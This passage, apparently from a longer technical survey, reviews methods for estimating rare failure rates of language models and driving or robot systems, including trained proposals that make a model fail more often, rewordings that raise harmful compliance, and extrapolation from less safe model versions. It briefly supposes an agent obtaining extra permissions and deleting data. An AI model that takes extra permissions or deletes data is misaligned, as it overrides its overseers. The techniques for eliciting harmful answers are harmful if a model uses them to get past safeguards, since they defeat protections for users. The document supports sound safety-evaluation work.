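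Some of the published estimates are far too low for the reference samples to confirm. One request to Phi-4 has an estimated failure rate of 5 in a trillion, while a rewording of it has a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. The wording may matter that much, but the estimate for the original request would also be very low if the proposal missed the target model's usual way of failing.

There is better evidence that the estimates can identify risky wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests 25 times, with no attempt to trick the target. They then took a subset of 100 requests and drew 100 direct samples for each original wording and for the rewording with the highest estimated risk:

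| Target model | Original wordings with a harmful answer | Riskiest rewordings with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Direct sampling confirmed that the wordings picked out using the weighted estimates were more dangerous. This check covers failures common enough to appear in 100 tries, and it tests the ranking more than the exact rates.

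### Training the proposal

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains small changes to the model's weights. These changes can affect each token differently depending on the preceding tokens, so they allow more flexible proposals than adding the same shift to the activations at every token.

Since a yes-or-no verdict gives no measure of progress, Yang and colleagues use a separate search signal, which they can calculate from the model's token probabilities even when no failure occurs. The verdict still decides which outputs count in the final estimate. In each training step, they draw a batch of outputs y from the current proposal and adjust the weights to increase the average of

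$$S(y)-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

S is the search signal. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the proposal's next-token probabilities and the target model's, summed over the output. Without this penalty, training would push the proposal toward whichever failure is easiest to produce. Yang and colleagues adjust λ during training, raising it when the observed weights become too uneven and lowering it when they are more even than needed.

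The signal must have high recall, giving high scores to nearly all the ways of failing, but it can also give high scores to some outputs that aren't failures. Suppose the failure is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. A signal that gives a high score to any delete command will also score attempts without the permissions highly. Those attempts waste samples, but they don't bias the estimate because they aren't counted as failures. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, the same signal would miss those failures, and most estimates would be too low. The penalty can't fix this, because the search never moves the proposal toward the missing failures.

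Yang and colleagues needed rare events whose true rates they could measure. In most of their tests, a "failure" meant that a particular token appeared in a short continuation of a prompt. An evaluator can add up the probabilities that the model gives this token at each position, stopping once the token appears. The average of this sum over ordinary continuations is exactly the event's rate. Even continuations in which the token never appears contribute to the average.

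With about a million continuations, this gave reference values accurate to about 1% for events as rare as one in a billion. Counting events that rare directly would have needed about 100 billion continuations for an error of 10%. The shortcut estimates the rates without any altered model, which also shows how artificial the events are. It can't be used for a failure that a judge can recognize only in a finished answer.

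They trained each proposal on 38,400 outputs. They then used 128 further outputs to estimate the rates of tokens that GPT-2 Small produces between once in 10 million and once in a billion outputs. 95% of these estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate (1.2 orders of magnitude). That is imprecise, but 128 outputs sampled directly from the model would almost certainly never have produced the token.

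The savings depend heavily on how rare the event is. These results for GPT-2 Small and ten-token continuations show the number of outputs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column includes the cost of training:

| Event | Rate | Outputs, direct sampling | Outputs, trained proposal | Total compute compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
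| Three common words, in order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more |
| Three words, in order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
| Three common words, in any order | 6.6 in 1,000 | 455 | 256 | 146 times more |
| Three words, in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
| One token (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | about 1,750 times less |

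Training one of these proposals took 213 seconds on a single graphics processor, enough time for direct sampling to produce about 46,000 continuations. Direct sampling meets this loose standard with enough samples to expect about three failures, so training a proposal saves time only for events rarer than about one in 15,000. For single tokens with rates between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the saving stayed above 800-fold at every level of accuracy that Yang and colleagues plotted, and for continuations of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. But each event needs its own proposal, so an evaluator interested in 20 kinds of failure would have to train 20 proposals.

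The larger of the two models, Gemma-2, has only 2.6 billion parameters, but it needed about 1,400 outputs from the proposal for single tokens in the same range of rates, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. Events that could happen in several orders were also harder to estimate, because the proposal had to cover every order.

Yang and colleagues deliberately chose informative search signals so they could study the proposal by itself. For a single token, the signal was that token's log probability, and it would be difficult to find such a direct signal for deception or data theft. They tested one form of mismatch, using a proposal trained to produce the word "connect". Its errors grew when they also counted other words as failures, and when they required other words to appear along with "connect".

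### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Logit Path Extrapolation, also from 2026, has no weights at all. It measures failure rates in a series of models between a less safe version and the target, then extends the trend to the target. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The in-between models average the logits z of the two versions at every token:

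$$z_\alpha=\alpha\,z_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{less safe}}$$

At α = 1, this is the target model. The method starts near the target and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. It then raises α again, drawing up to 100 answers per step, and stops at the first step where none comply. To estimate the target's compliance rate, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends the line to α = 1.

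Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, a tenfold drop for each 0.1. The line then predicts a rate of one in 100,000 at α = 1. But with 100 answers per step, the 1% figure is based on about one failure. If chance produced two failures instead, the line would be flatter and the prediction about 16 times higher. Using more steps reduces this error. However, stopping at the first zero tends to make the estimate too high, because the last rate in the fit is included only if at least one failure occurred there.

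The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a version altered to refuse less, using harmful requests that the target model had never complied with in 100 tries. They measured how well the estimates separated requests that got a harmful answer within 100,000 tries from those that did not. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. This reduction applies to sorting requests into two groups, and an estimate can be several times too high or too low and still put a request in the right group.

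The method also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the proposal was the less safe model alone, without mixing or switching. The result is weak evidence about how the method compares with importance sampling that uses the tuned proposals of Angell and colleagues.

The straight line is an empirical pattern, and there are mathematical reasons for it to bend in either direction. For any single answer, averaging the logits makes the log probability curve downward as α rises, so a line fitted in the middle ends up too high at the target. Adding up many different failing answers has the opposite effect, because as α rises, the kinds of failure typical of the less safe model fade quickly and those typical of the target model make up more of the total. The true rate then falls more slowly than the line.

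The second effect is the main objection to the method, because a less safe model may fail in different ways from the target. Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer of type A twice in a million tries and one of type B 18 times in a million. The less safe model gives type A constantly but type B no more often than the target does. At every step in the fit, almost all failures are type A. The line can predict the rate of type A perfectly and still estimate the total failure rate at 2 in a million, when the true rate is 20 in a million.

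Importance sampling would also usually miss type B in a sample of 1,000 answers, but a large enough sample would include it and weight it correctly. Adding samples to the extrapolation would only estimate the wrong line more precisely. Training the less safe model to fail as often as possible doesn't solve the problem either, since the model could fail more often by producing even more of type A.

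### Splitting promising answers

Weighted Ensemble uses the target model itself, without altering it. Liu and colleagues adapted the method in October 2026 from simulations in physics and chemistry. The model writes many answers at once, and the evaluator pauses it at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure and discard some of the others.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 90 look harmless and 10 look risky. The evaluator draws 50 copies from each group and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies, so each harmless copy has a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018 and each risky one has 0.1/50 = 0.002. The model then continues all 100. If 10 of the risky copies end in failure and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002, or 2%.

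The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the answers, because copying and discarding leave each group's total weight unchanged and the target model writes every token. Poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues group answers by the model's internal activations while there is too little text for a judge to score, and later by the judge's score.

They tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced about 12 toxic stories per million. Each sample taken with the best grouping was worth about 2.2 direct samples. Two other groupings were worse than direct sampling. A sample was worth 0.38 direct samples when grouping by the judge's score throughout, and 0.18 when grouping at random.

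Applying the same calculation to their results for the method of Angell and colleagues gives 0.63, which would also make that method worse than direct sampling in this experiment. But their tests on Llama-3.1-8B raise doubts about how well they had tuned the method. A steered proposal helps only if it makes failures more common, and on one request it gave a harmful answer 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the target model.

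Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. When the threshold was lowered in the toxic-story test, the two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble that grouped by internal activations stayed within about 2% of the direct estimate.

A 2.2-fold gain is small compared with the savings from a good proposal. Splitting also works only if failures develop gradually. If a failure depends on one token that the target model chooses once in a million times, the partial answers that will fail look no different from the rest before that token, and copying them doesn't make the token more likely.

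### Why long outputs are harder

The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models add up in its logarithm. If many tokens make small and roughly independent contributions, the log weight is approximately normal, with some variance σ². Since weights average 1 under the proposal, the mean of the log weight must be −σ²/2, and the mean square of the weight is e<sup>σ²</sup>. The effective sample size, as a share of the N answers drawn, is then

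$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}\approx\frac{(E_q[w])^2}{E_q[w^2]}=e^{-\sigma^2}$$

If each token adds 0.05 to the variance, the share shrinks quickly with length:

| Tokens written | Variance of the log weight | Effective share of the sample | Share of answers carrying half the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% | 24% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.08% |
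| 1,000 | 50 | 2 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 8 in 10<sup>13</sup> |

At 100 tokens, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 13 of the answers that together carry half the total weight. At 1,000 tokens, it would contain none, and the weights in the sample would nearly always add up to far too little. The effective sample size could still look acceptable, because its calculation uses only the sampled answers.

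This applies to all answers together, but the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the weights of the failures. A proposal that made every failure 1,000 times more likely would give them all the same weight, whatever their length. The training penalty in Iterative Unalignment is meant to bring the proposal closer to this, and it worked reasonably well over short lengths. For single tokens with rates between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, estimates for GPT-2 Small took about 350 outputs at a length of 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,100 at 50.

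Only the tokens that the model writes add to the variance. A long prompt, a file that an agent reads or a reply from a simulated user has the same probability under both models given the same preceding text, so it cancels out of the weight. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a one-line answer, all 2,000 tokens count toward the weight, even if the judge reads only the answer.

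An agent might write 10,000 tokens during a task. To keep an effective share of 0.7%, the variance per token would have to be 0.0005, a hundred times less than in the table. Switching back to the target model stops the variance from growing. If the steered model writes only the first 20 tokens, at 0.05 each, the total variance stays at 1 and the effective share at 37%, however long the output is. But steering the first 20 tokens is unlikely to help with a failure that depends on a decision halfway through the task. The evaluator could instead use the altered model only around risky decisions, such as whether to run a delete command, but would have to know in advance which decisions those are.

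Logit Path Extrapolation and Weighted Ensemble avoid these products of ratios but have other problems on long agent tasks. For Logit Path Extrapolation, a straight-line trend measured on single answers may not hold for a whole task. Weighted Ensemble has to copy an agent's run partway through, along with its environment, including any files the agent has changed. This may be impossible if the agent is using a live web service.

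None of the papers on these methods reports a test in which evaluators fitted a proposal on short prompts and then used it on long agent tasks. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and conversations with several turns, but leave testing them to future work. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. The estimate from such a transfer would still be unbiased, because the weights would come from the two models' probabilities on the agent task itself, but it could be very imprecise. A proposal with an effective share of 0.7% on 100-token answers would have an effective share of about one part in 10<sup>217</sup> if it wrote all 10,000 tokens of an agent's output and differed from the target model by as much at each token.

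## Dividing a budget between cheap and costly runs

More cheap runs give the evaluator more failures to fit a proposal to, but only costly runs enter a reweighted estimate. Time spent improving the proposal therefore leaves less time to measure the failure rate with it.

In an earlier example, a cheap run took one second, a costly run took 30, and one case in 500 failed on each test. The evaluator spent 130,000 seconds on 100,000 cheap runs and 1,000 costly ones. To see whether that was a good split, suppose each costly run has a variance of 2 + 80/k, relative to the squared failure rate, where k is the number of cheap failures used to fit the proposal. The 2 is the variance under a well-fitted proposal, with a third of runs failing and all failures weighted equally. The 80/k is an invented penalty for fitting to few failures. The same 130,000 seconds then give these results:

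| Cheap runs | Cheap failures | Costly runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 4,167 | 4.9% |
| 35,000 | 70 | 3,167 | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 125,000 | 250 | 167 | 11.8% |

The best split gives about 27% of the total time to cheap runs. With ten times the budget, that share falls to about 11%, because more cheap runs barely improve a proposal that is already good, while every costly run still adds precision.

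### How accurate the cheap model should be

An evaluator can also pay for a more accurate cheap model. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, call a surrogate context-aware if the evaluator chooses its accuracy with the later costly runs in mind. They write the total cost as

$$mC+M\,c(h)$$

Here m is the number of costly runs and C is the compute each one takes. Building the proposal takes M runs of the surrogate, each using c(h) compute, where h is the spacing of the grid on which the surrogate solves its equations. A finer grid is more accurate but takes more compute.

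Alsup and Peherstorfer show that the mean squared error is at most a constant times e<sup>Kδ(h)</sup>/m, where m is the number of costly runs, δ(h) measures the surrogate's error, and K is another constant. As the surrogate improves, the exponential approaches 1, and further accuracy barely lowers the bound. The remaining error depends on the number of costly runs and the shape of the proposal. Their proposal is a single Gaussian, which usually wouldn't match the target distribution even if the surrogate were perfect.

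Suppose the surrogate's error is proportional to the square of the grid spacing, and the compute it needs is inversely proportional to the spacing. The spacing should then be proportional to the cube root of the target mean squared error. Making that target 1,000 times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many costly runs, but a grid only 10 times finer.

In one experiment, Alsup and Peherstorfer inferred six unknown heat-conduction values from noisy temperature readings. The full model divided the material into 256 pieces, and the surrogates used 8 to 64. The proposal fitted poorly with the coarsest grids, but refining the grid soon stopped improving the fit. They report speedups of up to tenfold across their examples.

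The method needs a pilot study to estimate the constants, which can be expensive. The error bound is also too loose for rare failures, because it limits the absolute error. To estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%, the bound would require at least 40 billion costly runs, while direct sampling needs about a million. The argument for a rough surrogate still applies to rare failures, but an evaluator would need a different formula to choose the surrogate's accuracy.

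### Waymo's adaptive method

Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS) uses the results so far to choose between cheap and costly runs. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues developed it at the self-driving car company Waymo and described it in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). They tested it on 44,911 recorded driving segments, each with 32 rollouts, or simulated versions of what happens next.

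For each rollout, they calculated the shortest time to collision, and for each segment they took the 25th percentile of those times. They set the threshold for a near-accident so that 1% of segments, or about 449, counted as failures. A costly run uses all 32 rollouts of a segment and counts as one unit of the budget. A cheap run uses five of them, chosen at random, and counts as 5/32 of a unit.

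BAMS connects the two levels with a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every segment. It assumes that similar segments have similar results, so a run on one segment also reduces the uncertainty about others like it. A neural network describes each segment with 12 numbers, which determine how similar two segments are. The model of a cheap result is

$$\theta_{\text{cheap}}(x)=\theta_{\text{costly}}(x)+\alpha(x)$$

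The error α is a Gaussian process with mean zero, independent of the costly result. If there are several cheap levels, each has its own error process. Cheap runs alone can't separate α from the costly result, so the method also needs some costly runs.

BAMS chooses the next run using the Gaussian process's failure probability P for each segment. The product P(1 − P) measures the uncertainty about whether a segment fails. It is 0.25 for a segment with a 50% chance of failing and about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. Its average over all segments is an upper limit on the variance of the surrogate's estimated failure rate. Calculating that variance exactly would require about a billion pairs of segments.

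BAMS estimates how much each possible run would lower this average and divides that reduction by the run's cost. Suppose a costly run would lower the average by 0.010 and a cheap run by 0.004. The cheap run is the better choice because it lowers the average by about 0.026 per unit of cost.

Sinha and colleagues spent 20 units on randomly chosen segments and then 30 more, in two batches, on runs chosen by this rule. Next, they fixed a proposal proportional to P<sup>2.5</sup>, drew about 2,250 segments from it, and reweighted the results from the realistic runs. The reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the Gaussian process is wrong.

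The exponent of 2.5 is surprisingly high, since the square-root rule would give ½ if the predicted probabilities were accurate. This suggests that the Gaussian process, trained on so few runs, greatly overestimated the risk of many safe segments. Sinha and colleagues chose 2.5 by comparing variances on data where they already knew every result, which an evaluator normally couldn't do.

They compared BAMS with seven alternatives, using the same number of costly runs in the final step. Recall is the share of all near-accidents that appeared in the final sample:

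| How the proposal was learned | Recall | Relative variance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 0.511 | 0.0085 | 9% |
| Gaussian process, random cheap and costly runs | 0.460 | 0.0143 | 12% |
| BAMS without the cheap level | 0.388 | 0.0097 | 10% |
| Gaussian process, random costly runs | 0.368 | 0.0570 | 24% |
| Gaussian process, costly runs chosen by predicted difficulty | 0.315 | 0.0367 | 19% |
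| Cross-entropy method | 0.096 | 0.0443 | 21% |
| Predicted difficulty alone | 0.051 | 0.0540 | 23% |
| Random scores ("Monte Carlo") | 0.048 | 0.1350 | 37% |

The difficulty predictions came from a model trained on simulations of other versions of the driving software.

Adding the cheap level raised recall by about a third, from 0.388 to 0.511, but the improvement in relative variance was within one standard error. At least 10% of the segments in BAMS's final sample were failures, so a shortage of failures accounts for less than half of the remaining variance. The rest comes from uneven weights, and finding more failures doesn't necessarily make the weights more even.

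The published comparison with Monte Carlo overstates how much BAMS improves precision. Sinha and colleagues report a variance 15 times lower, but their Monte Carlo baseline sampled segments according to random scores, which made the weights uneven for no benefit. Ordinary direct sampling of 2,250 segments would have a relative variance of about 0.044, so BAMS reduced the variance about fivefold. The cross-entropy method did no better than ordinary direct sampling, and using predicted difficulty alone did worse.

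The experiment was also an easy test of combining fidelities, because the low-fidelity level runs the same simulator with 5 rollouts instead of 32. Its estimate for a segment is noisier and can be wrong by chance. These results don't show how well BAMS would work if the low-fidelity simulator left out sensor faults.

BAMS divides the learning budget between cheap and costly runs, but Sinha and colleagues chose the size of that budget themselves. They set it at 50 units, only about 2% of the total cost. For the same total, doubling the learning budget would have made the final estimate more precise if it lowered the variance per final run by more than about 2%. Sinha and colleagues also note that BAMS, like subset simulation, needs a graded score.

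### Estimates from the surrogate alone

An evaluator can skip the final sample and calculate the failure rate directly from the surrogate. This leaves more of the budget for improving the surrogate, but any errors left in the surrogate can bias the estimate.

*An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) divides runs between cheap and costly models of an automated car when another vehicle cuts in front of it. Only two inputs varied, the distance between the vehicles and how fast that distance was changing. The reference distribution came from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. The costly model updated the car's speed every 0.2 seconds, and the cheap models every 0.5 to 5 seconds.

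Like BAMS, the method picks the run with the greatest expected benefit per unit of cost, but it models the costly result as the cheap result plus a separate correction, whereas BAMS does the reverse. The estimated accident rate is then the share of recorded cut-ins that the surrogate predicts would bring the vehicles too close together.

Gong and colleagues measured the cost of getting the middle 70% of repeated estimates within 10% of the true rate, which was about 1.5 in 1,000. One costly run counts as one unit:

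| Cheap model's time step | Error in the cheap model's own accident rate | Cheap runs chosen per costly run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap model | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 seconds | 8% too low | 6.6 | 42 |
| 1 second | 19% too low | 6.2 | 38 |
| 2 seconds | 25% too low | 8.2 | 39 |
| 5 seconds | 217% too high | 4.1 | Over 60 |

A model that took less computation to run still halved the total computation required, even though it was 25% off by itself. The 5-second model took the least computation, but the method chose it less often because its results were less informative. It predicted accidents in a whole region of safe cases, and the estimates hadn't reached the required accuracy when the experiment ended at 60 units. Gong and colleagues had started with 200 runs of this model, which made the surrogate inaccurate from the start.

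Direct sampling would need about 72,000 costly runs to meet the same standard. A few dozen well-placed runs are enough here because the problem has only two inputs and a fairly simple boundary between safe and unsafe cases. The same number would cover very little of a space with a hundred inputs.

For problems of that size, *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) improves the surrogate only where the proposal is sampling. The method starts with a neural network trained on 512 ordinary costly runs. At each stage of a cross-entropy search, it draws 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and runs the costly model on 70 of them. It chooses candidates that are close to the predicted boundary between safety and failure but different from one another and from earlier runs. It then retrains the network and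 uses it to update the proposal.

The final estimate uses the usual weights p/q, but relies on the surrogate to classify cases as failures. The weights correct for how the evaluator chose the cases, but not for the surrogate's classification errors. If the surrogate misses a tenth of the failures by weight and makes no other errors, the estimate will be about 10% too low on average, however many samples the evaluator draws.

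In three heat and diffusion problems with 100 inputs and failure rates between 6 and 14 in 100,000, the average estimates were within 3% of the reference values. Gao and Karniadakis report using about 220 costly runs per estimate, roughly a nineteenth of the 4,200 or so used when the costly model guided the search throughout. But they reused the same 512 initial runs for 50 repeated estimates and counted only about 10 of them toward each. A single estimate would need all 512, bringing its total to about 720 costly runs, or about a sixth of 4,200.

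Choosing the new runs at random from the same candidates made the estimates 22% to 63% too low. In the diffusion problem, they were 22% too low on average but varied by only 6.6% between repeats, a consistent error like the one in the pendulum experiment of Corso and colleagues. The repeats shared an initial surrogate, so their spread doesn't include any variation that a different starting sample would have caused.

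On that problem, an established method based on a Gaussian process met its stopping rule after 220 costly runs and estimated a failure rate of zero, although the true rate was about 1.4 in 10,000. At that rate, 220 ordinary cases would usually contain no failures, and the surrogate had learned to predict none.

An evaluator could remove the bias from the method of Gao and Karniadakis by running the costly model on fresh cases from the final proposal. If a third of the cases failed and the failures had equal weights, 200 runs would give a relative error of 10%. Those runs would add about 28% to the computation for a single estimate, which is reasonable when the result will support a claim about safety. In the diffusion problem, the surrogate-only estimates were more precise than this, but the evaluator would have had no guarantee that they were accurate.

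### Carrying a surrogate over from earlier models

Evaluators of a new language model often already know how earlier models did on the same questions. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), developed at Google DeepMind, uses those records in place of a cheap test. It builds a Gaussian process from the old scores and updates it with a few answers from the new model.

Each score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In the version that generally worked best, the starting prediction for the new model on each question is the earlier models' average score. If the earlier models that failed one question also tended to fail another, the new model's failure on either one raises its predicted risk of failing the other.

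The estimated failure rate is the average prediction over all questions, a calculation known as Bayesian quadrature. ProEval chooses the question whose result should most reduce the variance of that average. Once the Gaussian process is fitted, the choice doesn't depend on the new model's answers, so an evaluator can select a batch in advance.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 16 models and nine benchmarks. With 1% of the questions, its error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.6 percentage points on a set of law questions, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. On grade-school mathematics, its error was 1.3 points, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. Across four benchmarks, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions to get within one percentage point of the true rate.

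ProEval often reached that accuracy after only one or two questions, so most of the information must have come from the earlier models. Its accuracy therefore depends on choosing the right ones. The error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was below one percentage point when the earlier model was Gemma-3-27B, but above 10 points when it was the smaller Gemma-3-12B. Across the comparisons, a bad choice of earlier models increased the error by up to 100 times.

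To avoid this, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only the models in the new model's group. It gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. Grouping requires some results for the new model, and models that behave alike on other benchmarks can still fail differently on the one being estimated.

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, but in a different sense from the reweighting proof. They assume that the new model's scores come from the same Gaussian process as the earlier models' scores, and that there are many more earlier models than questions asked of the new one. Under those assumptions, the estimate equals, on average, what an evaluator who knew the true process would infer from the same answers. It can still differ systematically from a particular new model's failure rate. Their error bound is useful only with a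 very large number of earlier models, which they suggest could include the many versions saved during development.

ProEval can miss new kinds of failure. If every earlier model passed a question, the question's starting prediction is zero, and its scores don't vary, so they can't be used to relate it to other questions. The prediction then stays at zero even if the new model fails the question, and nothing in the method favors choosing it. Such failures add nothing to the estimated failure rate, however many there are. Another version of ProEval measures similarity from the questions' text, so it can learn from these failures, but it is usually less accurate. It beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks with no earlier results.

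The experiments involved common failures. In random samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 17% of the questions in one reasoning benchmark and 7% of the mathematics questions. An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is useful at those rates, but if the true failure rate were one in 10,000, an estimate of zero would also be within one percentage point.

Huang and colleagues also compared ProEval with methods that use simpler surrogates to choose questions and then reweight the new model's results. With 1% of the questions, one of these methods did worse than random sampling on five of the nine benchmarks. When failures are common, reweighting can help only a little, and a small sample leaves a lot of random error. For rare failures, an evaluator could use ProEval's predictions as a proposal and reweight the results, as BAMS does with driving segments. The proposal would also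 have to include some of the questions that every earlier model passed.

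## Combining paired cheap and costly results

An evaluator can also include cheap results in the estimate itself as a control variate. In the earlier example, the failure rate across 1,000 paired cases was 3.1% in the realistic test and 2.6% in the cheap one, while the rate in 100,000 extra cheap runs was 2.0%. Subtracting the whole 0.6-point gap between the two cheap rates from the realistic rate gave 2.5%, but subtracting only part of the gap would have given a more precise estimate.

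### The best coefficient

Write F for the costly result and G for the cheap one, with n pairs and k extra cheap runs. The control variate estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\bar F_{\text{paired}}-\beta\,(\bar G_{\text{paired}}-\bar G_{\text{extra}})$$

If all the cases come from the reference distribution, the two cheap averages have the same expected value, so the bracket is zero on average. The estimate is then unbiased for any β chosen in advance, however wrong the cheap test is. If the extra cases come from another distribution, any difference between the two expected values biases the estimate, and more runs won't remove that bias.

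The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\left(1+\frac{n}{k}\right)\right]$$

This is a quadratic in β. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, set its derivative to zero and substitute the result back, where ρ is the correlation between F and G:

$$\beta^*=\frac{k}{k+n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

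Suppose that 31 of the 1,000 paired cases failed the realistic test, 26 failed the cheap test, and 20 failed both. The correlation is then 0.70 and the best coefficient is 0.75, so the estimate becomes 3.1% − 0.75 × 0.6%, or 2.65%. Its variance is 48% lower than that of the estimate from the realistic runs alone. Subtracting the whole 0.6% gap would lower the variance by 43%.

One extra cheap run per pair gives half of the possible reduction, and ten give 91%. In simulations from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the gains leveled off at about 10 to 20 extra runs per pair.

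The evaluator has to estimate β. Doing so from the same pairs adds a very small bias, which separate data would avoid. Moderate errors in β do little harm. Pham and Gorodetsky (2021) prove that any coefficient between zero and twice the best one lowers the variance (*Ensemble approximate control variate estimators*).

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians developed a closely related method for combining a few careful measurements with many machine-learning predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the predictions over a large set of cases, then correct that average by the mean prediction error on a small measured set. They call the correction the rectifier. With cheap test results in place of predictions, this is the control variate estimate with β = 1. The 95% interval is

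$$\hat\mu\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F-G)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{k}}$$

In the example, the two tests disagree on 17 of the 1,000 pairs, which gives a combined failure rate estimate of 2.5% ± 0.8 points. The realistic runs alone give 3.1% ± 1.1 points.

This formula can badly understate uncertainty when failures are rare. If neither test finds a failure in 1,000 pairs, the estimated variance of F − G is zero, and the interval is as narrow as if the cheap test were known to match the costly one perfectly. By the rule of three, the tests could still disagree on up to about 0.3% of cases, which may be far more than the failure rate.

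Angelopoulos, Bates and their colleagues also give a way to build an interval without a normal approximation. The evaluator builds one interval for the rectifier and another for the average prediction, then adds their endpoints. For a 90% interval, the rectifier's interval could have a 9% chance of missing its true value and the other a 1% chance, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 10%.

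With β fixed at 1, poor predictions can make the interval wider than the one from the costly data alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) instead fits β, so that it shrinks toward zero when the predictions are uninformative.

All this assumes that the predictor is independent of the paired data. If the evaluator has to train it on those pairs, they can simply train on half and use the other half for the estimate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that uses every pair for both purposes, with each case getting its prediction from a model trained on other cases. It produced narrower intervals than splitting the data in half.

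### Driving logs and reconstructed scenes

Luo and colleagues, at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, applied the control variate estimate to real driving. Their simulator rebuilds a scene from the car's sensor logs, so each real drive has a simulated counterpart with the same road, traffic and driving software. They measured the car's distance to the nearest vehicle and its average deviation from the center of the lane.

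At intersections, there were 138 pairs of real and simulated results, plus 781 extra simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same variance with real drives alone would have taken 807 samples. Across both measures, at intersections and on curves, the variance reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

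The correlation was so high that the number of simulations was the main limit. With 781 extra runs for 138 pairs, the formula gives a reduction of at most 85%. With 10,000 extra runs, the reduction would be over 96%.

These savings are for estimating an average distance, not a crash rate. The distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends mostly on where the other cars were, which the simulator copies from the log. The simulator's success at reproducing that distance is therefore weak evidence that it would reproduce a collision.

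The correlation was lower when Luo and colleagues compared a simulation in which other road users follow fixed paths with a more compute-intensive one in which they react. It was only 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second at intersections, which limits the saving to 18%. They raised the correlation by training a small neural network to predict the reactive simulation's result from all the fixed-path measurements and features of the scene. The network helped even when they trained it only on other types of scene, which left all the pairs available for the estimate.

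Simulation barely helped on a four-legged robot. Simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of 0.07, and the correction lowered the variance by 0.3%. Training a network on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance was about 6% lower than with 200 real runs and no simulation. Luo and colleagues say that matching this result without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 pairs used for training.

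### Robot arms with imperfect simulators

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the same idea for robot arms that pick up objects and put them down. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp without a successful placement. They tested a policy (the software that controls the arm) trained only to pick up a tomato, and π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 pairs:

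| Policy and starting positions | Extra simulations | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 700 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, four positions | About 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
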